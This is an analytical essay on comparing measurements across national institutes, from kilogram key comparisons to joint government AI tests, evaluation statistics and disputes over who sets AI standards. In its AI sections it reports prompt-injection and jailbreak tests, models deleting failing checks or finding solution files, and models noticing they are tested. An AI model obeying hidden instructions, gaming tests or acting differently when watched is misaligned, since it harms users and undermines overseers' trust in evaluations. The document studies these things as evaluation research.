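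In *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) found a chi-squared of 5.5 for the 2024 comparison, below the limit of 16.9. Only Canada was outside its range, with a deviation of 20.2 micrograms when 19.8 was allowed. One such result among ten laboratories could easily be chance, but Canada was also too high in 2021, so a small undetected error there, or an error shared by other laboratories, seems more likely to me.

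China's institute sent two standards to the 2024 comparison, and its results for them disagreed by 195 micrograms. The institute checked its figures and found nothing wrong. Stock and colleagues suspect that one standard changed mass after the institute measured it. They couldn't confirm this, but they and the institute agreed to leave that standard out. If the institute had sent only that standard, the error would have been much harder to separate from a fault in the experiment.

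The current consensus value has applied since 1 March 2026. The BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* gives the mass of the old prototype as 1 kg − 12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. The difference from one kilogram was −2 µg in 2021 and −7 µg in 2023.

Stock and Davidson took the average of the reference values from the three comparisons:

$$\frac{-18.8 - 15.2 - 10.7}{3} = -14.9 \text{ µg}$$

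The specialists' best estimate would have moved the scale by 7.9 micrograms. The rules allow them to limit any one change to 5 micrograms, so they set the value at −12 micrograms. This is 2.9 micrograms from their best estimate, a small difference compared with the uncertainty of 20 micrograms. They accepted it so that the scale wouldn't jump whenever an experiment improved or a new institute joined.

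The comparisons still depend on metal objects because the BIPM needs something stable to link one to the next. It keeps twelve platinum-iridium working standards and uses three of them only once every five years, so that it can detect wear in the others. It introduced this scheme after discovering the 35-microgram drift of 2014. Institutes will keep using a consensus value until the experiments agree well enough. Among other conditions, at least five experiments must give consistent results in two comparisons in a row.

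### Cost, delay and the limits of recognition

Comparisons take a lot of work, and the large institutes do most of it. Henson says their directors expected a heavy load in the early years but didn't foresee that it would stay heavy as more countries and fields joined. The 2016 review recommended that the total effort not rise further, and that usually no more than three institutes from each region take part when one object travels from laboratory to laboratory.

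The process is also slow. The third kilogram comparison began in September 2024 and changed the world's mass scale 18 months later. NIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page archived in 2012, warned customers that some NIST services might be more precise than their database entries, because adding new claims took time. Such delays do little harm when standards change by a few parts in a billion, but an AI model could be out of date before its comparison ended.

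Repeating a comparison in the same way makes it easier to compare new results with old ones. But in comments on draft rules published by the BIPM, specialists in temperature measurement complained that this tended to keep obsolete practices in use. AI evaluators will probably have to choose between comparable results and up-to-date methods more often, because their methods become outdated faster.

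The agreement's most important limit is that the signatories recognize only one another's measurements. It covers only the institutes, so a regulator can still demand a calibration from NIST, though the database gives the regulator good evidence that it doesn't need one. A calibration certificate also doesn't show that a product is safe. A boiler's pressure gauge may read correctly to within its stated uncertainty, but somebody still has to decide how much pressure the boiler should withstand and how to test it. Similarly, American and European regulators could accept each other's force measurements in crash tests and still require different dummies.

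## Joint AI testing by government institutes since 2024

Measurement institutes compared metre bars and resistors for a century before they agreed to accept one another's certificates. Governments began comparing AI tests in November 2024, when ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. Each member takes part through a government-backed institute or office that tests advanced AI systems.

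The Network's first year was unsettled. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists a change of administration in Washington, a new name for the British institute, and about five months of 2025 without a decision on who would chair the Network. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name. Britain became its coordinator for 2026.

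By then the members had held three joint tests.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Harmful requests in five categories | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
| Languages | 14 on one benchmark | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
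| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, plus Japan and Australia in one language each | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |

The second test also had a smaller hacking part, and in the third France and South Korea ran variations of their own.

### One maths test, three scores

The first test was a trial of the procedure. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although the set was probably saturated. All three institutes gave Llama eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Llama scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, more than 5 percentage points below its score in the American one.

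The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and cut off long answers at different points. After they corrected these differences, Singapore scored 96.2%, the United States 96.4 ± 0.5% and Britain 94.8 ± 0.6%. If those ranges are standard errors, the pairwise rule for comparing laboratories allows the American and British scores to differ by up to 2 × √(0.5² + 0.6²), or 1.56 points. They differed by 1.6 points, so they disagree by a narrow margin.

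The results agreed less on reading comprehension. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the text doesn't answer, the model scored 73.3 ± 0.4 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 ± 0.3 in the American one. The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, but their stated uncertainties allow for a difference of only about 1. This time the gap came from different methods rather than a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The stated uncertainties presumably covered chance variation within each set-up but not the choice of set-up, which had a much larger effect.

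### Ten languages

The second test measured whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes translated the prompts into up to nine languages, including French and Telugu. Singapore ran the two models being tested, a third model marked their answers, and native speakers at each institute marked them again.

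Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English. The gap could be much larger for particular attacks. In Japan's own run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The automated marker disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, often because the model had given a warning and then helped anyway. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people judged 81 unacceptable, but the automated marker flagged only 41 of those. A tester who relied on it would have reported that about 90% of the answers were acceptable, instead of the 80% that people found.

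Human markers also disagreed. A French and an English marker saw similar answers to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French marker thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Some prompts tested different things in different countries, whereas a length doesn't depend on where it is measured. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which the Canadian team pointed out has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

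### Agents

In the third test the institutes moved on to agents, AI systems that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry them out. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests, such as for a fake identity. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger.

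The better model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. Two automated markers disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

These pass rates mix safety with competence. An agent failed if it did harm, but on some harmless tasks it also failed if it couldn't work the tools. In Farsi, incompetence sometimes raised the pass rate instead. One model passed more of the sensitive-information tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that it was worse at following the hidden instructions when they were in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

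Seah and colleagues give the better model's English pass rate as 57% in the main results and 60% in the French chapter. The figures may differ because one calculation left out tasks that the markers couldn't classify. For example, 89 passes would be 57% of all 156 tasks but 60% of 148.

The hacking tests were the most systematic work the Network has published. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, on two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. The testers began with a standard set-up that allowed ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and command-line and Python tools, then changed one setting at a time.

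Most changes, such as rewording the prompt, removing one tool or doubling the token limit, hardly altered the success rate. A higher "temperature", the setting that makes a model's output more random, did lower one model's score. (The summary of findings attributes this to the other model, probably by mistake.) The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, the same model succeeded in about 67% of attempts on Intercode and 10% on Cybench.

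Reading the transcripts also exposed faults in the test. One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Some of these tasks were still solvable, but the scores are probably too low.

### Who ran the models

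*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies what each member did in all three tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and Canada wrote detailed analyses of Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of either running a model. The United States helped lead the first test and took no part in the third. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025.

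After the first test, the institutes mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. That gave them results in more languages than any one of them could have graded well. It also means the first test is still the main published evidence on whether two governments get the same score from the same model. In that test, the scores matched only after the two sides fixed their programs together.

### From principles to a procedure

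UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, match their elicitation effort to that purpose, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Testers should also check transcripts for faults, report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings to non-specialists, state uncertainties, and consider other languages and cultures.

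The members had not agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritize on a small budget, how much to publish, how rigid report templates should be, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. By July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), three institutes had published papers on these questions, the French on budgets, the Canadian on how much to publish, and the Singaporean on testing whole products.

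The eight points cover how to describe a test, but not which quantity to measure or which tasks to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, goes further, but mainly for capability tests that a program or another model can mark. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and leaves most questions about agents to other documents, so most of the second and third joint tests fall outside it.

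Under the guidance, a tester first defines the ability to be measured, then looks for existing benchmarks that measure it and inspects the questions by hand. The tester then sets a protocol that scores all models by the same rules, though prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. This would have made the SQuAD disagreement easier to interpret, because the three institutes would have had to declare whether they wanted to measure typical or best performance.

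A tester who tries many prompts and reports the best score on the same questions will overstate the model's ability, because some prompts do well by luck. The guidance's most specific rule is therefore to divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. The tester must not look at the final set before the final scoring. These shares are rules of thumb, and scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. On a 100-question test with a 60% success rate, the standard error rises from about 5 percentage points to between 9 and 11 when only 20 to 30 questions count.

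Testers should then label each version of the test, start with small runs, and keep complete logs, including those of the automated grader. They should record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can have different abilities depending on the provider. To catch a badly configured model, they should check that early results roughly match scores published by the developer or in other evaluations.

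That last check is a sensible way to find faults, but it could lead testers to treat the developer's number somewhat like a reference value. Testers are likely to look harder for mistakes when their score is well below the developer's than when the two match. The guidance also sets no minimum number of attempts or maximum acceptable uncertainty, leaving testers to balance precision against cost.

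### NIST's guidance and two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US draft guidance on automated benchmarks that NIST's AI centre released for public comment shortly before the February agreement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the agreement as reflecting much of the centre's work. The Network took three design principles from the draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

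A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for evaluation. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes how such models can separate an AI system's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the questions of that kind that could have been asked. The two accuracies have very different uncertainties.

Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks and a model attempts each one ten times. It succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the other half, so its average is 50%. The variance from attempt to attempt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for every task. The success rates also vary between tasks, with a variance of 0.4² = 0.16. The standard uncertainties are then

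$$u_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{40 \times 10}} = 0.015, \qquad u_{\text{general}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{40} + \frac{0.09}{40 \times 10}} = 0.065$$

A tester can claim a score of 50 ± 1.5% on these 40 tasks, but only 50 ± 6.5% on tasks of this kind in general. Even with unlimited attempts, the wider margin of error would fall only to 6.3%, because the tester would still have seen just 40 tasks. The formula for that margin also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, and benchmark authors seldom choose tasks at random.

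### A joint test beside a key comparison

The joint tests resemble the key comparisons of national measurement institutes, but much of the machinery is missing.

| | Key comparison | Joint AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratories measure | The same object, such as a resistor | The same model on the same tasks |
| Reference value | Usually a weighted mean of their results | None |
| Uncertainty | Required with every result | Given by two of three institutes in the first test |
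| Outlier | Blind check for errors, after which the result stands | Shared debugging, after which the score changes |
| Link to earlier rounds | Institutes or objects common to both | One hacking benchmark, Cybench, used in the second and third tests |
| Consequence | An institute may have to change its published claims | None |

Under the rules for key comparisons, the organizer would have left out Singapore's scores because they came without an uncertainty, and Singapore would have had to recheck its work blind. The AI testers instead debugged together, which was a good way to learn and probably found the fault faster. They also published the original score beside the corrected one. But a search that ends when the scores agree can miss any mistake that all the institutes share.

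An average would make a poor reference value for some AI tests. Errors in measuring a resistor can go either way, so the mean of several good results is probably closer to the truth than most of them. But weak elicitation only lowers a score. If the institutes wanted to know the most that Llama could do on SQuAD, the American institute's score of 82.7 was a better estimate than the three institutes' average of 77.8. The other two scored 5 and 9 points lower than the American institute. Using the highest score is also risky, since the model may have seen the answers or found a way to cheat. An organizer would have to read the transcripts of the best run before adopting its score as the reference.

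The human markers were the closest thing to a reference, because the institutes judged the automated markers against them. People also disagreed about borderline answers, so that reference needs a stated uncertainty. The Network could estimate it by having two institutes mark the same answers independently. Australia, Japan and South Korea moved toward this in the third test by checking Singapore's English marks.

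### Why AI systems are harder to measure than lengths

Unlike the length of a steel block, an AI system's score depends on the tester's effort. In the third joint test, doubling the token limit gained almost nothing, but Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The Network's guidance points to later British work in which larger budgets did raise success rates on cyber tasks. Seah and colleagues advise trying several budgets on a comparable model first and setting the limit above the point where scores stop rising. This is workable, though the limit will need checking again for each new generation of models.

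Test questions and answers can also leak into a model's training data, raising its score without making it more capable. A block's length, by contrast, doesn't change when someone publishes it. Costa's audit of the public record lists findings of such contamination among the events that changed what benchmark scores meant. The joint tests are vulnerable because they drew mostly on public benchmarks, and Vij and colleagues put their translated prompts in a public repository that any developer could train on.

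Keeping the questions private, which is the usual reply and the one the Network's guidance suggests, prevents outsiders from checking the test. Testers found the wrong file name in Intercode because they could read both the task and the transcripts, and a similar error in a secret test might lower scores for years. The Canadian institute's paper recommends that evaluators publish a test's purpose and method and withhold only the sensitive data and techniques. Several institutes could also inspect the secret questions on everyone's behalf, which would find more errors but give more people the chance to leak the questions.

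The AI model being tested can change or become unavailable. Its developer can update it, and a company that hosts it may compress it to save money, which can reduce its abilities without any notice to users. Output can vary even at temperature zero, because servers process requests in batches. Open-weight models such as Llama avoid much of this, since a laboratory can keep its own copy. But the better agent in the third test was a closed model, available only through its owner. If the owner withdraws it, nobody can repeat the measurement. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that all ran on time-limited grants, credits or access, so many testers would lose the means to repeat a measurement even if the model remained available.

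Developers and their models can both optimize for a test score instead of the ability being tested. The American team raised Llama's SQuAD result well above the others just by improving the instructions, and a company whose sales depended on a benchmark could do much more, for example by training on questions in the same format. Models also find shortcuts. The Network's guidance lists cases where models looked up the answers online, deleted the checks they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. Testers should cut off internet access and scan transcripts for cheating, but a scanner will miss kinds of cheating it can't recognize.

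Some models also recognize the test. In the third joint test, at least two of one model's English transcripts and five of the other's suggested that the agent had noticed the simulation. One agent filled in an application with a fake identity, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. A model might behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing is real, or better because it thinks someone is watching, so the tester can't tell which way to correct the score. Newer models more often mention being tested. More realistic tools would help, as would the Network's rule that testers report such remarks beside the result. But according to the guidance, a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this.

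Costa thinks that the problems complicate AI measurement without making it hopeless. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and looks at what happens when evaluators replace one version of a test with another. METR, a research organization, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before an AI system fails half the time. It revised its tasks, and seven systems have results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale the new results rise 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, so a system that was four times as good as another on the old version is about

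$$4^{1.206} \approx 5.3$$

times as good on the new one. No single conversion factor links the two versions, unlike yards and metres. The 95% range for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the distortion could be slight or severe.

Costa's remedy resembles what insulin laboratories do when they replace a standard. Evaluators would run the same systems, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, on both the old and new versions of a test. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems if the results scatter as much as they do now. The audit found seven systems that had been run on both versions of METR's test, and six for another pair of benchmarks.

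Ten governments together could afford a panel of that size, but its members would have to come from more than one testing programme and keep dozens of old models running, including closed ones that only the developers can supply. In Costa's sample, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR. The sample isn't exhaustive, so the true share may be lower, but a second group repeating METR's measurements would show how much of the trend comes from the AI systems and how much from METR's way of testing them.

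## Disputes over who may set AI evaluation standards

The ten members of the Network that ran the joint tests do not include China, whose companies make the strongest AI models that anyone can download. Chinese and American experts meet elsewhere, in the committees that write voluntary standards, in a metrology working group and at the United Nations. These bodies admit different people and decide in different ways, so a country's choice of venue partly determines who will have the most influence there.

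### Five venues

| Venue | Who belongs | How it decides | Who pays | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Consensus | Each member's institute | Joint tests, shared practices |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI (SC 42) | National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones | One vote per participating country | National bodies and the experts' employers | Voluntary international standards |
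| European committee on AI (JTC 21) | European national standards bodies | Votes counted by country and by population | National bodies, industry and some EU money | Standards that support EU law |
| BIPM task group on AI | Scientists from national metrology institutes | No votes by state | The scientists' institutes | Vocabulary and guidance |
| United Nations | 193 states | One vote per state in the General Assembly | UN secretariat and donors | Scientific reports, an annual dialogue |

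SC 42 belongs to two bodies that publish industrial standards, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote, it takes eleven votes against to block a draft, so no country can stop or impose a standard alone.

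Working groups write the drafts before anyone votes, though, and a country that sends many experts has more say there. China had more than 100 experts registered in SC 42 at the end of 2025 and led two of its five working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written by a European standards expert posted to China. Chinese experts had led six published standards and were leading five more. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set a goal of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. According to Science and Technology Daily's *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026), a Chinese official said in November 2026 that the country was leading 29 basic international AI standards and coordinating another 49 for particular industries. The 29 aren't directly comparable with SESEC's eleven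 because they cover all of ISO and IEC. China seems to have followed the approach Büthe and Mattli credited for Europe's success, working through a single national body.

Leading work on an international standard doesn't commit a country to using it. A Chinese team leads the SC 42 document on the risks of generative AI, and some of the same people, from Alibaba Cloud, proposed a Chinese standard on the subject. They borrowed the international draft's framework but said its technical requirements were unlikely to apply directly in China. Many Chinese experts at a meeting wanted to publish the national version first, to gain what SESEC calls a first-mover advantage. The two documents could have similar headings but different tests.

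JTC 21 writes the standards that the European Commission requests to support the EU's AI law. Since a 2022 change to EU rules, only the national standards bodies of EU countries and their closest partners, such as Norway, decide on standards the Commission requests. The British body belongs to the European standards organizations but has no vote on these standards.

The BIPM group is much smaller. BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI* gives its terms of reference from February 2025, under which the group is to write a common vocabulary, advise on traceability, uncertainty and bias, and explain to AI safety bodies what metrology can offer. The chair of a wider BIPM forum appoints the members, who are scientists from national institutes. The group's current chair, Martin Koval, comes from the Czech institute, and it met three times between March and June 2026. An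 earlier member list, in BIPM's *FORUM-MD ad hoc Task Group on Secure and Trustworthy AI*, includes the American institute, NIST, and its Chinese counterpart, NIM, but it dates from when Britain's NPL held the chair, so either may have left since.

The UN includes nearly every country but is furthest from running tests. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, and an annual dialogue between governments. It appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's job is to summarize research, so it won't write tests.

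China has also proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. In a July 2026 speech there (People's Daily, 2026), Xi Jinping called on all countries to build a fair system of AI governance together.

### China's plan for AI metrology

In May 2026 two Chinese agencies published a guideline on building a national system for measuring AI. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) names them as the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees the country's metrology and standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The guideline covers six areas:

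- foundational support
- general technology
- core technology
- technical specifications for metrology
- the metrology services industry
- the use of AI in metrology itself

According to *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (Dai, 2026), a Chinese news agency report, the guideline's stated aim is to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable". It calls for reference datasets of the highest metrological quality, research on monitoring what happens inside AI systems, and measurement work in 14 sectors, including manufacturing, healthcare and transport. SAMR says it will set up research and application centres and start with pilots in healthcare and in its own regulatory work.

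This is close to the programme that Perrier and others proposed in 2025, which would put agreed datasets at the top of a traceability chain. It is still a plan, and officials have not announced a working reference dataset.

Neither Dai nor Tang (2026), in the English-language *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*, mentions any international work in the guideline. Both say that China should develop measuring devices with its own intellectual property. SAMR's general metrology plan for 2026 does cover work abroad. According to SESEC's *SAMR Sets 53 Metrology Work Priorities in 2026*, the plan includes more participation in mutual recognition and cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme.

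Nationally owned equipment needn't be an obstacle to shared standards, since every institute in the kilogram comparisons owns its equipment. But the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) system depends on institutes comparing results, which is harder with a reference dataset than with a kilogram if the dataset's owner wants to keep the questions secret.

China may also want to measure different things. At the standards meeting that SESEC attended, an official said that China had long borrowed its testing methods from abroad and was moving to a "closed-loop" system in which chips, models and tests would all be domestic. *建立以实践为标准的人工智能评价体系* (Liu, 2026), an essay by a Tsinghua University computer scientist, argues that countries should base their evaluation standards on national conditions. Liu writes that public leaderboards reward ability regardless of cost, which pushes the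 field towards larger models and more computing power. Liu would also measure efficiency, and would test whether an AI system used in a township clinic understands the local dialect, or whether one that helps farmers recognizes local crop diseases.

These are reasonable things to measure, and an American benchmark would probably miss them. But a country with less computing power also gains if the agreed test rewards efficiency, much as Britain gained from a meridian its charts already used. Liu wants industries to keep their task collections confidential and rotate them. This would protect the tests from leaks and make them hard for foreigners to check.

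The American position is also openly national. In February 2026 NIST said that its AI centre, CAISI, takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, and for measurement science of the highest standard.

The delegates of 1875 also represented national interests, and they dealt with this by dividing up the bureau's keys and offices. The Network could not apply such rules because it has no laboratory or staff of its own.

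### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). CAISI compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

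CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. When testers hid malicious instructions in an agent's task, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

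The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said CAISI's report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer who modifies open models, replied in the essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had found weak safety training and presented it as a national threat, with no evidence of spying or hidden malicious code.

Hartford's criticism applies more to the presentation than to the measurements. The hijacking and jailbreak gaps are too large to blame on small differences in set-up, and they matter to anyone who builds an agent on a DeepSeek model. The political test is weaker evidence because it counted the misleading claims of only one government. A neutral version would have included claims by other governments, such as the American one. The cost comparison is also weaker because many companies host DeepSeek's models at different prices.

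The dispute is as much about who did the measuring as about the results. CAISI is a US government body whose mission includes helping US industry, and the rival models were made in the US. National metrology institutes usually avoid this problem because a key comparison tests laboratories rather than ranking products on sale.

Another institute could settle much of the argument by repeating CAISI's tests. DeepSeek's weights are public, so Singapore's or Japan's institute could rerun the public benchmarks and publish its own figures. No one else can run CAISI's private benchmarks unless it shares them. A Chinese laboratory would face a further obstacle because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. American testers can therefore examine leading Chinese models much more easily than Chinese testers can examine leading American ones.

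### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The second dispute, which involved no governments, was over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems written by professional mathematicians. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

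OpenAI commissioned 300 math problems and could see most of the solutions. Several of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they hadn't known that one company would have this access, and some weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back about 50 solutions so it could check scores independently. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

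In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one in the December test, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different selections of problems.

The held-back set is a useful safeguard, but it can detect only a large effect. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems, and a tester compares its score on 250 problems the company has seen with its score on 50 it hasn't. The standard uncertainty of the difference is

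$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 0.067$$

so the two scores would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A company that gained 5 points from seeing the answers would probably escape notice.

Epoch's best defence is that hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians cost a lot, and AI companies have both the money and a reason to want them. The funding did less damage than OpenAI's access to the solutions and the secrecy about who was paying. The members of the Metre Convention also paid for the standards they would use, but their dues were published and no member could open the vault alone. Epoch could have disclosed the funding from the start and given OpenAI only a small sample of the solutions. If OpenAI had refused those terms, Epoch would have lost the contract, which is an argument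 for paying for such tests with public money or contributions from several companies.

### The Paris Call and the quantum laboratories

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that month that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Because "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when to test, the signatories avoided the question of whose test to use.

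National metrology institutes have set up a more practical kind of club for quantum technology. *Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization* (Kaneko, 2026) describes how the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) called in June 2025 for closer work between "trusted national measurement institutes". In October, eight institutes from the G7 countries and Australia signed a memorandum in Paris to create NMI-Q. Britain and the United States chair it jointly for its first term.

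NMI-Q's laboratories will test measurement methods, for instance by sending the same device to each member in turn. They will pass the results to the ISO/IEC committee on quantum technologies, which writes the standards. Chinese experts sit on that committee, and one of them leads its working group on quantum random number generators. China can therefore vote on the standards that come out of NMI-Q's experiments, although it has no say in the experiments themselves.

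Kaneko compares NMI-Q to VAMAS, a similar project for advanced materials that grew out of a 1982 G7 summit. VAMAS began with a small group of rich countries and later admitted others, including China, so such a group can expand.

### Starting with like-minded countries

A small group can move quickly, and its members can share information they wouldn't give to everyone. The eight quantum laboratories signed their agreement about four months after the G7 leaders' statement. The Network published its first joint test in the month it was founded. Some tests check whether an AI system can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. These tests contain dangerous details, so governments have good reason not to give them to rivals. Members that already trust one another can also learn from their mistakes in private, as three institutes did when they found that their programs gave Llama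 different maths scores.

The history gives some support to starting without every country's agreement. The Metre Convention went ahead without Britain and the Netherlands, which joined later, whereas reform of the leap second stalled because the ITU usually decides by consensus. The Network might also have stalled if it had needed China's agreement from the start.

Any state could join the Metre Convention, but a new laboratory can join NMI-Q only if all eight founders agree. A single government could therefore keep China out of NMI-Q indefinitely.

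### Starting with everyone

The best argument for a universal body is that the tests have to cover the leading models, most of which come from the United States and China. If a model fails a test in one of these countries and passes in the other, a third country that wants to use it has to decide which result to trust. In 1884, Luiz Cruls made a similar argument for satisfying France. The argument is stronger for AI scores because they have no fixed conversion like the one between Paris and Greenwich time.

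A club that starts first also builds an installed base, because by the time it invites outsiders, its members have written the software, trained the staff and put the test into contracts. Newcomers then have to choose between adopting a system they did not help design and keeping their own. China's "closed-loop" plan suggests that it is already preparing to keep its own. The People's Daily commentary *让人工智能标准成为国际合作“通用语言”* (2026), whose title calls AI standards a "common language" for cooperation, says that countries are moving from discussing the technology to discussing how to write rules that all parties can use. The commentary is an argument from a government newspaper, but it is probably a sign that China wants to take part in writing the rules.

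The existing universal bodies don't yet offer much of an alternative. The UN panel doesn't test anything, and countries can adapt SC 42's documents until the versions no longer agree. The case for including everyone from the start is therefore stronger for basic work such as vocabulary and ways of stating uncertainty, where there are no secrets to protect, than for tests of dangerous abilities.

### Scientists or diplomats

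Supporters of an expert bureau point out that metrology institutes already do this kind of work and cooperate across political divides. NPL's position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* claims a leading role for such institutes in building confidence in AI. BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* describes a meeting where a French scientist discussed measuring bias and uncertainty in AI models and a German scientist discussed reference data.

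The low profile of national metrology institutes may help keep their disagreements from becoming political. Duncan, in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, calls them some of the most important national bodies that many people have never heard of. A disagreement between two laboratories over a mass standard rarely becomes a diplomatic incident. When the Chinese institute had an odd result in the last kilogram comparison, the scientists settled the matter among themselves.

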